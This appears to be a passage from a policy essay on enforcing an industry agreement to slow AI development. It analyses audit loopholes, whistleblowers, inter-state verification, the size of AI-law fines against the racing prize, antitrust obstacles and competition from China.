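Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry most about loopholes such as renting computers that do not appear in the logs and describing capabilities research as something else. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be as low as about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company with a limit of 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent, which is nearly a third more than its allowance but far less than the 66 per cent it would use in an open race. An audit can therefore make defection less profitable even if it misses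 small breaches.

They also want companies to publish the figures through a channel where false statements are punishable. The safety framework that California already requires would be enough at first, but financial disclosures or a dedicated law would be better. A company could then face a penalty for lying about its research even if the research was legal. Executives and directors would also have a personal reason to check whether the figures were true.

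### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a secret project long before an auditor does. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly warned about the threat to humanity, days before the four leaders endorsed pacing. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

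The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports it is 63 per cent in a team of 100 and 18 per cent in a team of 20. As AI takes over more of the research, companies may need fewer people who could expose them. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

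Staff also have money at stake. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, but employees whose wealth consists of AI shares still have a reason to keep quiet about anything that would lower their price.

### Checking another state

ABC News reported that Amodei listed several agreements rival governments could make. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A joint requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

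The order makes sense given the racing gain at stake in each agreement. A government gives up almost nothing by stopping terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to cheat on the first agreement. A speed limit restrains the work that could win the race, so it would need the best inspections and the heaviest penalties.

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI development to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify, because counting missiles is easier than checking what chips are doing. New START, the last major treaty of this kind between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. Satellite images can be used to find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they don't show whether its chips are serving customers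 or training a new model. Inspectors would need to see the logs or rely on tamper-proof devices that record what the chips do.

Governments may be reluctant to allow this. Anthropic withheld evidence from publication partly because it might help other developers, including American ones, and a government would presumably be even more careful about what it showed a foreign rival. A modest agreement that both sides can check seems better than an ambitious one they can't, even though it would leave most of the race unrestricted.

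### Fines and the size of the prize

None of the main laws on advanced AI makes it an offence to develop AI too quickly. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they create. A company that races breaks these laws only if it also neglects one of those duties.

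In California the maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission, which gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, can demand up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The Act's better-known maximum of 7 per cent applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.)

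Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion and would gain $200 billion by coming first instead of second, a conservative estimate for companies valued above a trillion dollars. In the running example, the gap between first and second place is 80, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium when the expected penalty for defection exceeds 6. At the same ratio, the company's expected penalty must exceed 6/80 of $200 billion, or $15 billion.

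| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Time the company takes to earn it | Share of the $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 11 minutes | 0.007% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 10% |

Making caution the dominant strategy would take a penalty of more than 16/80 of the prize, or $40 billion. If inspectors catch only four racers in five, the $15 billion penalty would have to rise to $18.75 billion.

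The European fine could come much closer to deterring a large company with other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had a turnover of about $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted all of it, the maximum fine would be $12 billion, or four fifths of the amount needed to deter racing for a prize of the same size. The law may therefore deter Google more than a specialised rival, although one racer is enough to cause the shared harm.

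The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's turnover, losing those sales would cost up to $10 billion a year, far more than the fine. But this power mainly concerns models sold in Europe, and a company could race for a long time on models it uses only internally. SB 53 does cover some internal use, since large developers must send California's government summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use.

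Fines of a few million dollars won't stop a company that expects to win hundreds of billions. The state laws probably do more good by forcing companies to disclose information, which could increase trust between developers that would rather be careful.

### Who could impose more?

In September President Trump pushed back against the companies' calls for a slowdown, and ABC News noted that the administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. He had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies may therefore doubt that even the existing state penalties will last, and a fine with an even chance of surviving in court deters half as much as one that is certain to survive.

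Competitors and investors can't easily punish defection in court. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave enforcement to the states' attorneys general, so a careful company can't use either law to sue a reckless competitor. Once AI companies sell shares to the public, investors can sue them for misleading statements, but a company that openly told investors it was racing would have little to fear from such lawsuits.

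Chip suppliers could refuse to sell to a defector, but the defector would keep the chips it already had, and the suppliers would lose a major customer. Some suppliers, such as Google and Amazon, also develop their own AI models, so a rival that lost access to their chips would suspect a commercial motive.

The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. This slows Chinese developers, but it does not penalise racing, because the restrictions apply however careful those developers are. To make the restrictions a penalty for defection, the US would have to offer to relax them in return for verifiable restraint, and reimpose them after a breach. That would give China a real incentive to hold back, but the chips sold under the agreement could help it catch up if the agreement failed.

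Customers can leave a company whose product harms them, but they rarely know how the company developed it, and many would happily use a product that came out of a race. A large buyer such as a government could demand an audit as a condition of its contracts, so that a defector would lose sales without a new law. This would work best on companies that depend on those contracts, and much less well on a company that expected its next model to be worth more than all the contracts.

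No treaty governs the pace of AI development, so governments have no agreed penalty to impose on one another. They would have to rely on trade sanctions or on racing in response, as the countries do in the repeated games.

### When the agreement is illegal

Competition law could punish companies for slowing down together. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is normally a cartel, and the authorities may treat a joint limit on AI models the same way. Under the American Sherman Act, a company faces a criminal fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. In the European Union, the maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

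Companies could therefore face larger fines for agreeing to be cautious, if the agreement is illegal, than for breaking AI safety laws. For the company with a turnover of $50 billion, an illegal agreement could cost $5 billion in Europe, compared with $1.5 billion for breaking the AI Act. In the United States, the ordinary maximum fine under the Sherman Act is a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

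Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Companies that restricted AI development because they feared a race would be making a similar argument.

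Antitrust law still allows competitors to set reasonable safety standards together and jointly ask legislators for stricter rules, and any company may slow down on its own. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually, which is legally safer than a contract among them.

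Individual promises are harder to enforce, though. If several companies jointly cut off a competitor that broke its promise, they could also be accused of organising a boycott. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to punishing defection than to being careful. A government could remove this obstacle by granting an exemption or by setting the limits itself, and Amodei has asked for official help with coordination.

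Some critics think this request is the real purpose of the campaign. On the day the four leaders endorsed pacing, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or a stunt for the midterm elections. Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors.

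Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run and OpenAI's September pause partly answer the challenge, since neither company waited for a law. The design of the rules also matters. A cartel of leaders would want to keep followers from catching up, but a limit on the most capable models restrains only the leaders and lets everyone else gain on them. Requiring an expensive audit of every developer, however small, would look much more like an attempt to exclude competitors.

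The suspicion has some basis, because the leading firms could save a lot of money if they all spent much less on the race. Berkowitz also suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on less favourable terms. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would profit from a common rule even if the danger were entirely real, so their benefit does not settle whether the rule is justified.

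### Developers outside the agreement

Chinese developers did not join the American calls for pacing, and Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them.

How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leaders slow down. Suppose American companies are six to twelve months ahead. If they go at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears in one to two years. At 80 per cent of full speed, it lasts two and a half to five years. This supports Amodei's claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, at least for a few years.

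The calculation could be too pessimistic, because followers learn from leaders. A company that copies a rival's methods, or trains its model on the rival's outputs (distillation), has less to copy when the rival slows down. The calculation could also be too optimistic if the leaders accumulate unused discoveries and somebody steals them. A slowdown without better security might then shorten the lead far more than the agreed speeds alone would.

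Published model weights create another difficulty, because anyone can copy them and fining the developer would not remove the copies. A regulator would have to deter the release, or accept that anyone with enough computing power could run the model and remove its safeguards.

In the summer of 2026, shortly before the employees' petition, a group of companies signed a letter defending such open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, as Willison recounts, it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban. It warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as the American lead, so open-weight developers have some reason to be suspicious. But a longer lead would also give the signatories of a pacing agreement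 more time before an outsider could overtake them.

Some penalties do reach outsiders. A Chinese company that sells a powerful model in Europe faces the same maximum fine, as a share of turnover, as an American one. The threat is weaker for a company that earns little in Europe, and it does not affect a government project that sells nothing.

An agreement among American companies could last for a while even without China, because each company has less to fear from a distant competitor than from a close one. The agreement could lapse if an outsider came within, say, three months of its members, to reassure them that they would not have to keep slowing down until they were overtaken. If the members had a nine-month lead and moved at half speed, an outsider would take a year to get that close.
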